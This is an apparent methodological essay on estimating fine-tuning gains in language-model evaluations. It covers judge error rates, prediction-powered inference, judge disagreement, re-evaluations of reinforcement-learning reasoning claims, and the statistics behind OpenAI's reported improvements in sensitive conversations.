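Error rates estimated from one model's labelled replies should not be reused for later models when measuring a before-and-after gain, because the judge's error rates can differ between models. In the example with an unchanged 40% rate, using the baseline's error rates for both models gives 40% for the baseline and (33 − 5) / 0.85 = 33% for the tuned model. This correction increases the false gain from 6 points to 7. Using the tuned model's own sensitivity of 75% gives (33 − 5) / 0.70 = 40%, which removes the false gain.

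Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference turns into the same formula if you reuse one model's labels for another, so you still need to label both models if you switch methods. The next table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in Fiedler's comparison, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
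| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

Sharing the error rates made both comparisons worse than no correction. Separate rates gave valid but very wide intervals, because the formula divides by s − f, which was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers. PPI++ got the direction right in biology, but its interval missed the true value. A second judge gave a similar overestimate, 13.7 points. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ gives it little weight and relies on the labels, so the labelled questions may have favoured Gemma by chance.

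Human labels alone can give a better estimate than labels combined with a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives how accurate a judge must be for its correction to beat using the labels alone, assuming unlimited judged replies. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of the replies are bad, and about 96% when 5% are. None of the seven judges tested met the condition on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies, though one did on an easier benchmark. PPI++ largely avoids this problem, at least with enough labels, because it can give a poor judge almost no weight.

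In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the judge's error rates to test a different claim, that a model's failure rate is below some tolerance. They calculate the failure rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the tolerance, then set the passing threshold below that to allow for chance. Suppose the tolerance is 25% and the judge has scored 10,000 replies. On 100 labelled replies, it caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable replies. It would therefore report a 26.3% failure rate for a model exactly at the tolerance. To pass at the 5% significance level, a model's reported rate must be below 22.2%, which corresponds to a true rate of 20.3%.

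If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a corrected rate of 24.1% would be low enough to pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap". The judge still helps, because with the 100 labels alone the observed failure rate would have to be below about 17.9%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered inference usually has more power, but defend their method because it shows whether the judge's problem is missed failures or false alarms, which would help a developer choose a better judge. But the test certifies only one model's failure rate, so a model could pass without having improved.

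*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range to get more from scarce labels. This reduces the variance but adds a small bias, and it helps most when labels are few. In a before-and-after comparison, the range would have to be wide enough to include a drop in the judge's sensitivity on the tuned model's replies, or the method could rule out the error that matters for the comparison.

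### Disagreement between judges

A developer with no budget for human labels might use several judges instead. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much results depend on the choice of judge. Three judges, using several wordings of their instructions, scored 141 replies from four leading models to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Messing then divided the variance of the average safety score among its sources.

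| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Overall differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |

Every other source accounted for less than 5%. Three judges are very few for estimating how much judges vary in general, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

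An ordinary standard error treats the judge as fixed and leaves most of this variation out. In the safety test and a test of political labelling, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected ones were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. Adding items doesn't close the gap. With N items and M judges, the main terms are:

variance of the average = item variance/N + judge variance/M + item-by-judge variance/(N × M)

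The middle term doesn't depend on N. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, Messing tried to estimate the average verdict across three judges and five wordings of the instructions. A 95% interval based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because it narrowed around the wrong value.

These multiples apply to a single model's score and would overstate the uncertainty of a before-and-after gain. If one judge is stricter than another with both models, much of that difference cancels in the subtraction. A judge's tendency to treat the two models differently doesn't cancel, and Messing notes that the analysis doesn't capture such interactions between judges and tested models.

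Averaging judges reduces the errors specific to each judge but not the errors they share. Suppose judges report false gains that average 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging nine independent judges reduces the standard deviation to 1, but the expected false gain is still 6 points. Arawjo's panel of six judges from six providers still produced the false difference between essay topics. Messing says that finding out which judge is correct requires labels from outside the panel.

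A small panel is enough to reduce variation between judges. In Messing's safety test, using three judges with three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much as using one judge with one wording. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as the single judge and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges decide whether AI agents had followed a safety policy, then rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent. For some judges, a rewrite changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than asking again with the same wording did. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on cases that human labellers had found clear.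 For a larger judge, the equivalent rewrites changed no more verdicts than asking again did, so the problem may be smaller with stronger models.

Changed verdicts don't necessarily change the gain, since they may affect both models' scores equally. A developer can check by scoring both models' stored replies again with two or three equivalent wordings of the judge's instructions, chosen before seeing any results. If the gain depends heavily on the wording, human labels are the only way to tell which wording gives the most accurate estimate.

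## Re-evaluating gains that others have published

When a developer has released both the baseline and the tuned model, outsiders can check the reported gain by running both with the same questions, prompt format, length limit, sampling settings and scoring rule. If the gain shrinks, part of it came from how the original evaluation treated one of the models.

Most published re-evaluations concern mathematical reasoning, where anyone can compare a model's answers with a key, so a gain means higher accuracy. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, so no reward model is needed.

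### One protocol for many models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many released models on six mathematics benchmarks. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a US competition, have only 30 problems each, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. AMC'23 has 40, so one answer moves it by 2.5 points. The researchers ran every model ten times on these three small benchmarks and three times on the larger ones. Each repetition used a different sampling seed, so the repetitions measure reply noise but not run noise.

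The table shows average accuracy for three baselines and some models tuned from them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 (reinforcement learning) | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (baseline) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
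| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (baseline) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker (supervised) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The developers of Open-RS reported gains of 10% to 15% on several of these benchmarks, but the re-evaluation found no significant gain. Among the models tuned from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR had robust gains. Its 8.3-point gain on AIME 2024 has an interval of about 2.8 to 13.8, which reflects only the randomness in replies to those 30 problems. The similar gain on the 2025 problems is better evidence that DeepScaleR would do well on new ones.

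Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Oat-Zero kept a 15-point gain on MATH500 and gained 7 points on AIME 2024, but nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older benchmarks. However, the baseline solved only two or three of the 2025 problems, so their greater difficulty could explain some of the contrast.

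Supervised training on worked solutions from stronger models gave the most consistent gains. The models compared also differed in their training data and starting points, so this doesn't show that supervised training is the better method in general.

The choice of evaluation software also affects scores. One model scored 22.2 on AIME 2024 with one program and 17.7 with another, averaged over three seeds with the same hardware and settings. A developer who takes the baseline's score from someone else's report and measures only the tuned model, with different software, could find a gain of 4.5 points even if the fine-tuning had no effect.

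### Baselines that scored too low

In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's baseline score with the score that the model's developer or Hochlehnert and colleagues had found for the same model. In most of the papers the baseline was much too low, and in several cases the tuned model scored below the properly measured baseline.

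One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention because it reported large gains on MATH500 even when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random or wrong rewards. Its baseline score was about 49%, compared with 64.3% in the re-evaluation. The last column of the table below subtracts that difference from each reported gain.

| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
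|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Any answer in the right format | 16.4 | about 1 |

The subtraction assumes that a better protocol would raise only the baseline's score. A commenter on the essay objected that it might add the same 15 points to every model, in which case the reported gains would be right. Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-running all the models would be better, but as far as they knew, the tuned models had not been released. They defended the narrower claim that if better sampling settings and prompts can raise accuracy as much as the training did, the training may not have improved reasoning. The commenter eventually took the essay to show that the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, which seems a fair summary.

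The same commenter noted that Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% for the model. Chandak and colleagues replied that this figure was for the full MATH benchmark, not the 500-problem subset, and that two other research groups had measured 63.6% and 64.8% on the subset.

### What the model learned

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), is another of the seven papers. Training on a single problem raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same baseline, which would leave a gain of about 22 points instead of 38.

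No confidence interval around the published scores would have revealed the problem. With 500 problems, even the unpaired interval for the reported gain runs from 31.9 to 43.3 points, far above 22. The interval describes how much the gain would vary if the researchers repeated the evaluation with other problems and the same poor prompt.

In an appendix to their paper, Wang and colleagues investigated the role of format by training the model with a reward for any answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong. That alone raised accuracy to 65.0%, so about 29 points of the gain did not require rewarding correct answers. Rewarding correct answers added another 7 to 9 points.

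They then tried the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B without training it, but with one solved problem in the prompt as an example.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no example | 51.0 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| Baseline, one example in the prompt | 75.4 | 30.1 | 41.3 | 37.4 |
| Trained on that example | 79.2 | 27.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |

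The example in the prompt produced most of the gain, and with it the untrained model beat the tuned one on two of the benchmarks shown. The choice of example mattered a lot, since four official examples from Qwen's developers raised the MATH500 score only to 59.2%.

Wang and colleagues had another language model look for the correct answer anywhere in the smaller model's replies. Accuracy by this measure was 35.8% before training and 74.6% after, almost the same as the scoring program's figures, so the gains did not come only from where the model wrote its answer. The untrained model often failed to finish properly, and about 40% of its replies ended in repetition. Training fixed this fault, which helps anyone who uses the model with that prompt. But learning to finish answers is different from learning to reason, and a good prompt might have fixed the same fault.

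The prompt template can cause a similar problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random rewards and concluded that the template had lowered the baseline's score. During training, the model's accuracy rose to about the level the baseline reached without a template.

### Are bad baselines the whole explanation?

A low baseline may not fully explain why random rewards helped. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three other explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm that reinforces the model's existing habits, leaked test problems, and the strength of the model. There is direct evidence of leakage. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

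In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for the third explanation. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, and found that training with random rewards or on a single example helped mainly on tasks the model could often solve if given several attempts. On one set of puzzles with no sign of leakage, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6%.

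However, their study may also have a low baseline. They measured 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Training with random, wrong and format-only rewards raised the score to 57.5%, 57.0% and 55.3%, all below the higher baseline. Three other methods raised it above that baseline: training with correct rewards (71.0%), rewarding the model's most common answer (69.4%) and training the model to be more certain of its replies (70.8%). The last two need no answer key. A better prompt could also raise the score of a model that can solve problems but often fails on the first attempt, so their result fits both explanations.

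The results on harder logic puzzles are more convincing. On the SynLogic set, correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while a format-only reward left it at 1.5%, so learning the format can't explain the gain.

Another re-test gave a different result for how much bad training data can improve a model. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B did no better when trained on wrong answers than when trained on format alone, and training on random answers left it 6.7 to 27.8 points below its baseline. The studies used different prompts and training settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

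### A gain that depends on where the program looks

Some format gains come entirely from scoring. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. A program usually extracts the answer from the model's text, and many such programs look first for a box, markup that mathematicians use to highlight a result. A baseline model that ends with "The correct answer is B" may then get no credit, while a tuned model that puts the B in a box gets credit.

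Lyu generated replies from released models and scored the same replies with several programs. These are the gains for one pair of models on 500 science questions:

| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | 30.6 |
| In a box or in an explicit statement (Lyu's own program) | 9.8 |
| In a box first, then for a letter in the text | 1.0 |
| Only on a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

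Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points when scored with the standard programs and 4.0 when scored with Lyu's program. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies without being told which model had written them. The standard programs were more likely to mark a correct answer as correct when the tuned model wrote it, so their sensitivity, in the sense used for judges, was higher for that model.

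The 82% should not be applied to other gains, because Lyu chose the prompts and used some of the scoring programs on benchmarks their developers had not used them on. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, format accounted for only 2% of the gain, with an interval of −18.5% to 19.9%, because that baseline already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Anyone with the stored replies can repeat the check by scoring them with a second program, without new training or sampling.

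### A faulty rival

A paper that introduces a new training method usually compares it with an established one. Errors in training the established method can also create an apparent gain. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined methods that mix supervised and reinforcement learning. The papers introducing these methods had reported better results than supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by reinforcement learning.

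They found two bugs in widely used training software. To save memory, the software splits each batch of examples into pieces and adds up the corrections computed from each piece. One bug discarded every piece after the first. The other averaged the error within each piece before averaging across pieces, so words in pieces with little text counted too much. The first bug was more harmful, and it affected only the supervised models, because the mixed methods they were compared with ran on different software that didn't have it.

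| Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Discarding bug fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |

Retraining with new seeds would not have exposed the bugs, because every run had them. The three faulty runs give an interval of about 46.3 to 50.3, which excludes the corrected score. Limozin and colleagues got a matching score of 53.8 from a separate training program and recommend this kind of cross-check.

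Poor settings also weakened another baseline. The developers of SRFT, one of the mixed methods, had trained their supervised model with a learning rate ten times lower than other researchers used. With better settings, SRFT's lead over supervised training shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the corrected supervised model averaged 52.2, and reinforcement learning raised this to 57.0. The best published mixed-method score was 53.2. These results are good evidence that the published comparisons were unfair, but weaker evidence about how the methods rank. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the mixed methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. LUFFY, one of the two, scored 46.3 when they re-ran it and 50.1 in its developers' paper. They also could not confirm that every paper's baseline had the bugs, and they acknowledge that a mixed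 method might still help if it started from a properly trained supervised model.

### What carries over to refusals and giving in

All these studies measured accuracy, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how much of a behavioural gain is real. But several of the same errors can occur when the metric is how often a model refuses or gives in.

The length limit is one example. If the tuned model has learned to discuss both sides before giving in, the limit may cut off some replies before that point, and the developer will count them as holding firm. Human labels would not correct this, because the labellers would read the same shortened replies. The developer should count how many of each model's replies reach the limit, and repeat the test with a higher limit.

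A program that detects refusals by searching for stock phrases can miss refusals that are worded differently. If fine-tuning replaces "I can't help with that" with a politer sentence, the measured refusal rate falls although the model refuses just as often. Scoring the stored replies with a second detector that doesn't rely on those phrases would show whether the model's behaviour changed or only its wording.

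Refusals can also distort accuracy. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares how a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version trained for reasoning answer factual questions. Unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63, but accuracy on the questions both models attempted barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals could see this drop as a success, even if many of the new answers are wrong guesses. The paper recommends tracking unanswered questions and the model's confidence alongside accuracy.

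Choosing a fair baseline is harder for behaviour than for capability. A mathematics benchmark is meant to measure what a model can do, so it makes sense to give the baseline the prompt that gets its best score. When the behaviour is giving in to users, the developer needs to know how often it happens in ordinary use, and should test both models with the system message and template that the product will use.

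The developer should still test the baseline with an added instruction to keep correct answers unless the user gives a good reason to change them. If that instruction alone lowers the rate from 40% to 31%, the tuned model's 30% is still an improvement on the original product, but the developer could have achieved nearly all of it without fine-tuning.

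## A developer's own report: OpenAI's 2025 update on sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. Because ChatGPT was already in use, OpenAI could measure the change in ordinary conversations as well as in tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) covers three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis, mania or other severe symptoms, those about self-harm or suicide, and those in which the user seems to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The headline figure, a 65% to 80% fall in replies that don't fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, comes from production traffic. Two other measures gave quite different numbers.

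| Measure | Severe symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic: fall in undesired replies since the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Automated tests: compliant replies, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

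OpenAI published no interval for any of these figures.

### What OpenAI disclosed about each measure

The production estimates describe the conversations that matter most but are the hardest for outsiders to assess. OpenAI published neither the number of conversations nor the failure rates before and after. Such conversations are also hard to find because they are rare. By OpenAI's estimate, about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 other messages. A small change in the detector could therefore change the measured failure rate considerably, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change for this kind of reason.

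Besides training the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and routed some sensitive conversations to safer models. It observed the 65% fall for self-harm while rolling out the improved model and additional safeguards together, so that figure can't show how much of the fall came from the training.

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their ratings don't measure the change between August and October. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says the whole exercise covered more than 1,800 replies, so each sample size probably counts the replies from all the models together. If the 677 replies came equally from two models and GPT-4o failed on 40% of its share, the confidence interval for the 39% reduction would be about 23% to 51%. If GPT-4o failed on only 20%, it would be about 13% to 57%. Both calculations treat the replies as independent.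 Under these assumptions, chance is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because two raters who each called a random 30% of replies undesirable would agree 58% of the time. At that rate, the clinicians' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, would be between 0.31 and 0.45. OpenAI calls their reliability "fair". It did not state whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

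The automated tests compare the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations in each area. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact mental-health scores, which rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. With 1,000 independent conversations, even an unpaired interval for that 65.3-point gain would run from 62.1 to 68.5 points, so prompt noise and reply noise can't explain much of it. But a language model scored the replies, and OpenAI published no error rates for this judge on either model's replies. OpenAI also used the same guidelines for training and scoring, so a high score means that the model learned to follow them, which is not quite the same as helping users.

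### How one update can produce 39%, 65% and 89%

A relative reduction is the fall in the failure rate divided by the baseline failure rate. In the mental-health test, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell 65 points, from 73% to 8%, which is a relative reduction of 65/73, or 89%. (The 65 points are unrelated to the 65% in production traffic.) The relative reductions in the other two tests were 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance.

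Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the comparison model. The three measures used different conversations and scoring, so we can't use the published figures to work out how often the August GPT-5 failed relative to GPT-4o. If the conversations and scoring had been the same, a 39% reduction from GPT-4o and a 65% reduction from the August GPT-5 would have meant that the August model failed 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o.

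The overall reduction also depends on the mix of failures, so the same update can have different, equally correct figures for different sets of conversations. Suppose an update eliminates 90% of one kind of failure and 50% of another. In traffic where the first kind makes up three eighths of the baseline's failures, the overall reduction is 65%. In a test where it makes up nine tenths, the reduction is 86%.

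Scoring errors also affect the ratio of two rates differently from the gap between them. If a rater's error rates are the same for both models, each reported rate equals the false-alarm rate plus a fixed multiple of the true failure rate. Subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels the false-alarm rate, but dividing one by the other does not. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 40% to 8%, a reduction of 80%, and each clinician misjudges 15% of good replies and 15% of bad ones. The clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 20.6%, a reduction of only 52%. Two such clinicians, erring independently, would agree on 74.5% of replies, which is within the range that OpenAI reported. Rating errors could therefore explain part of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the others, although some disagreements between clinicians may reflect real differences of opinion about what makes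 a good reply.

In the running example, the developer could describe the fall from 48 failures to 36 as a 25% reduction. To put an interval around it, one works with the logarithm of the ratio 36/48, because the errors of a ratio are lopsided and those of its logarithm are closer to a normal curve. With b prompts improved and c worsened, the paired formula is:

SE of log ratio = √( (b + c) / (baseline failures × tuned failures) )

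This gives a standard error of √(36/(48 × 36)), or 0.144. The natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a range of −0.571 to −0.005. Exponentiating these limits gives ratios of about 0.57 to 0.995, so the 95% interval for the reduction is about 0.5% to 43%.

A fall from 4 failures to 3 would also be a 25% reduction. If two prompts improved and one got worse, the interval would run from a 72% reduction to a doubling of the failure rate. Without the underlying counts, readers of a relative figure can't see this difference or tell whether the change affects one reply in ten or one in ten thousand.

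### Tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such cases help find problems, and a test that every model passes can't measure progress. But choosing cases this way can exaggerate improvement through regression to the mean, because cases chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time.

Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on each of 100 prompts and 60% of the time on each of another 100, so its overall failure rate is 40%. A developer collects one reply to each prompt and keeps the prompts on which the model failed. On average that leaves 80 prompts, 20 from the easier half and 60 from the harder half. If the developer samples the unchanged model again on these prompts, its expected failure rate is (20 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.6)/80, or 50%. Using the original replies as the baseline would make this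 look like a fall from 100% to 50%.

Collecting fresh baseline replies removes that error, because the baseline then also fails 50% of the time. A second error remains if the tuned model has different weaknesses. Suppose that, like the baseline, it fails 20% of the time on half of the 200 prompts and 60% on the other half, but its hard half is unrelated to the baseline's. It will fail on 40% of the selected prompts, so the test will show a gain of 10 points even though both models fail 40% of the time across all 200 prompts.

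This second error is larger when a model tends to fail on the same prompts each time. If the rates were 5% and 95% instead of 20% and 60%, the baseline would fail on 90.5% of the selected prompts and the other model on 50%. In practice, a tuned model usually shares many of its baseline's weaknesses, which reduces the false gain.

OpenAI ran the new tests on the August model retrospectively. If it generated new replies for this, it avoided the first error. The second is harder to rule out. If both models failed on 7.4% of a large pool of conversations, and the August model's failures were concentrated in the ones OpenAI selected, selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the mental-health test. The production estimates are evidence against this extreme case, provided that OpenAI did not also choose the production conversations for earlier failures. They suggest a real improvement,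 but don't show how much selection contributed to the difference in test scores.

OpenAI could find out by scoring both models on conversations chosen without looking at any model's replies. It could also collect conversations on which the October model failed and test the August model on them. If the August model did much better than the October model on those, choosing conversations that either model failed would be a poor way to compare the two. OpenAI could help readers judge the risk by publishing which models' failures it used.

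According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), many of the test conversations also contain undesired replies from past models in earlier turns, and these conversations are typically very long. Anthropic uses a similar test, in which Claude continues real conversations that older models sometimes handled less appropriately. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Such tests measure whether a model can recover from a bad start, but not how often a new model would get into that situation by itself.

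A test can avoid favouring the newer model by adapting its attacks to each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both a fixed and an adaptive test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In the fixed test, attacker models generated a set of prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and the card says that lower scores for those models are expected as a result. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This tests whether the new model resists unfamiliar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage if that attacker also targeted them. In the adaptive test, the attackers respond to the model they are facing and change their strategy over several turns, so each model faces attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

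### The same two models, scored again

In November 2025, OpenAI published new scores for the August and October models. The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge found acceptable under OpenAI's policies.

| Test | October report | Gain | November report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3 to 92.6 | 65.3 | 25.1 to 94.4 | 69.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 to 97.6 | 46.9 | 68.8 to 98.6 | 29.8 |
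| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5 to 89.0 | 8.5 | 85.8 to 94.3 | 8.5 |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4 to 93.3 | 5.9 | 89.3 to 89.3 | 0.0 |

The mental-health gain remained, but the gain on self-harm intent disappeared. On emotional reliance, the August model's score rose by 18 points although the model had not changed. With 1,000 independent conversations each time, chance would rarely move the score by more than about 4 points, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the judge or some other part of the test. It had said in October that the new tests might evolve. The relative reduction for emotional reliance was about 95% both times, even though the gain in points fell by more than a third.

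Outsiders can't determine what changed. Willison, a software developer who blogs about new models, complained that OpenAI had given "vanishingly little detail" about these tests beyond the category names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that year's August updates, warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier reports.

### Choosing the checkpoint, the metric and the stopping point

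Even when the set of prompts is fixed, picking the best checkpoint can also inflate a gain. Suppose the developer in the running example saved ten checkpoints during training, tested each on the same 120 prompts and kept the best. If all ten were equally good, their measured rates would still differ because of reply noise, which has a standard deviation of 2.83 points here. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint would look about 4.4 points better than it is. A measured gain of 10 points would then correspond to a true gain of roughly 5.6.

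If the checkpoints really differ, part of the highest-scoring checkpoint's lead is real and the developer is right to keep that checkpoint, but its measured score is too high. Testing it again on fresh prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its gain.

This kind of selection can also make the next model look worse. On the November mental-health test, the October model scored 94.4% and its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 88.3%. If OpenAI had picked the October version partly for its high score on this test, some of that drop would be expected even if the new model were no worse. OpenAI did not publish how it chose which version to release.

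Choosing among metrics has a larger effect, because the full standard error applies. If a developer measures twenty unrelated behaviours, each with a standard error of 4.9 points and no true change, the largest measured gain will be about 9 points on average, close to the 10 points in the running example. Corrections for multiple comparisons can deal with this, but only if the developer discloses all twenty.

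OpenAI's addendum is more informative than a headline would be because it lists thirteen content categories, including one that got slightly worse. It also reports a loss outside the target behaviours. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%, with an unpaired interval of about 1 to 5 points for the increase. Twelve of the thirteen categories improved, which would be very unlikely if the categories were independent and nothing had changed. But OpenAI had built all thirteen tests around its existing models' failures, so regression to the mean could raise the scores together.

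The third choice is when to stop collecting data. Suppose the true gain is zero and the developer tests 120 prompts, checks for significance at the usual cut-off, and adds another 120 if the result isn't significant. The chance of a false positive is about 14% with up to five such checks and about 19% with up to ten, compared with 5% with a single check. If there is a real gain, the estimate will tend to be too large, because the developer stops when it happens to be high.

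A developer who wants to check early can use a sequential test, which sets a stricter cut-off to account for repeated checks. One standard version with five equally spaced checks requires a P value below about 0.016 at each check to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The result in the running example would not pass at the first check, so the developer would continue to 240 prompts. Tests that allow a check after every prompt are more flexible but usually need more data.

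A developer can manage most of these problems by writing a plan before seeing any results. The plan should name the main metric, the judge and its instructions, the number of prompts and replies, and the rule for stopping. It should also set aside prompts that nobody uses for training, choosing checkpoints or revising the judge. The developer can still explore other metrics afterwards, but should test any surprising improvement on new prompts before announcing it.

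### Later reports

OpenAI's May 2026 follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, describes training and short safety notes that help the model recognize a risk that emerges gradually. In long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Across separate conversations, the corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%. OpenAI disclosed less than in the 2025 update and gave no starting rates, test sizes or intervals for these results.

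A 50% improvement in safe replies could mean many things without a starting rate. If the improvement is relative, safe replies might have risen from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters. If it is in percentage points, they might have risen from 40% to 90%. A reader also can't compare it with the previous year's 65% to 80% reductions in failures, because it measures a rise in safe replies. Measured that way, the earlier mental-health result would be a 239% improvement.

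Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, gives margins of error for many of its safety tests. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the new model responded appropriately 60% of the time and its predecessor, Mythos 5, 54% of the time, each with a margin of 14 points. If these are 95% margins from independent samples, the interval for the 6-point gain runs from about −14 to 26 points, though a paired interval might be narrower. Anthropic describes the two models as comparable, but the wide interval is also consistent with a substantial change in either direction. The margins imply only about 50 independent conversations per model.

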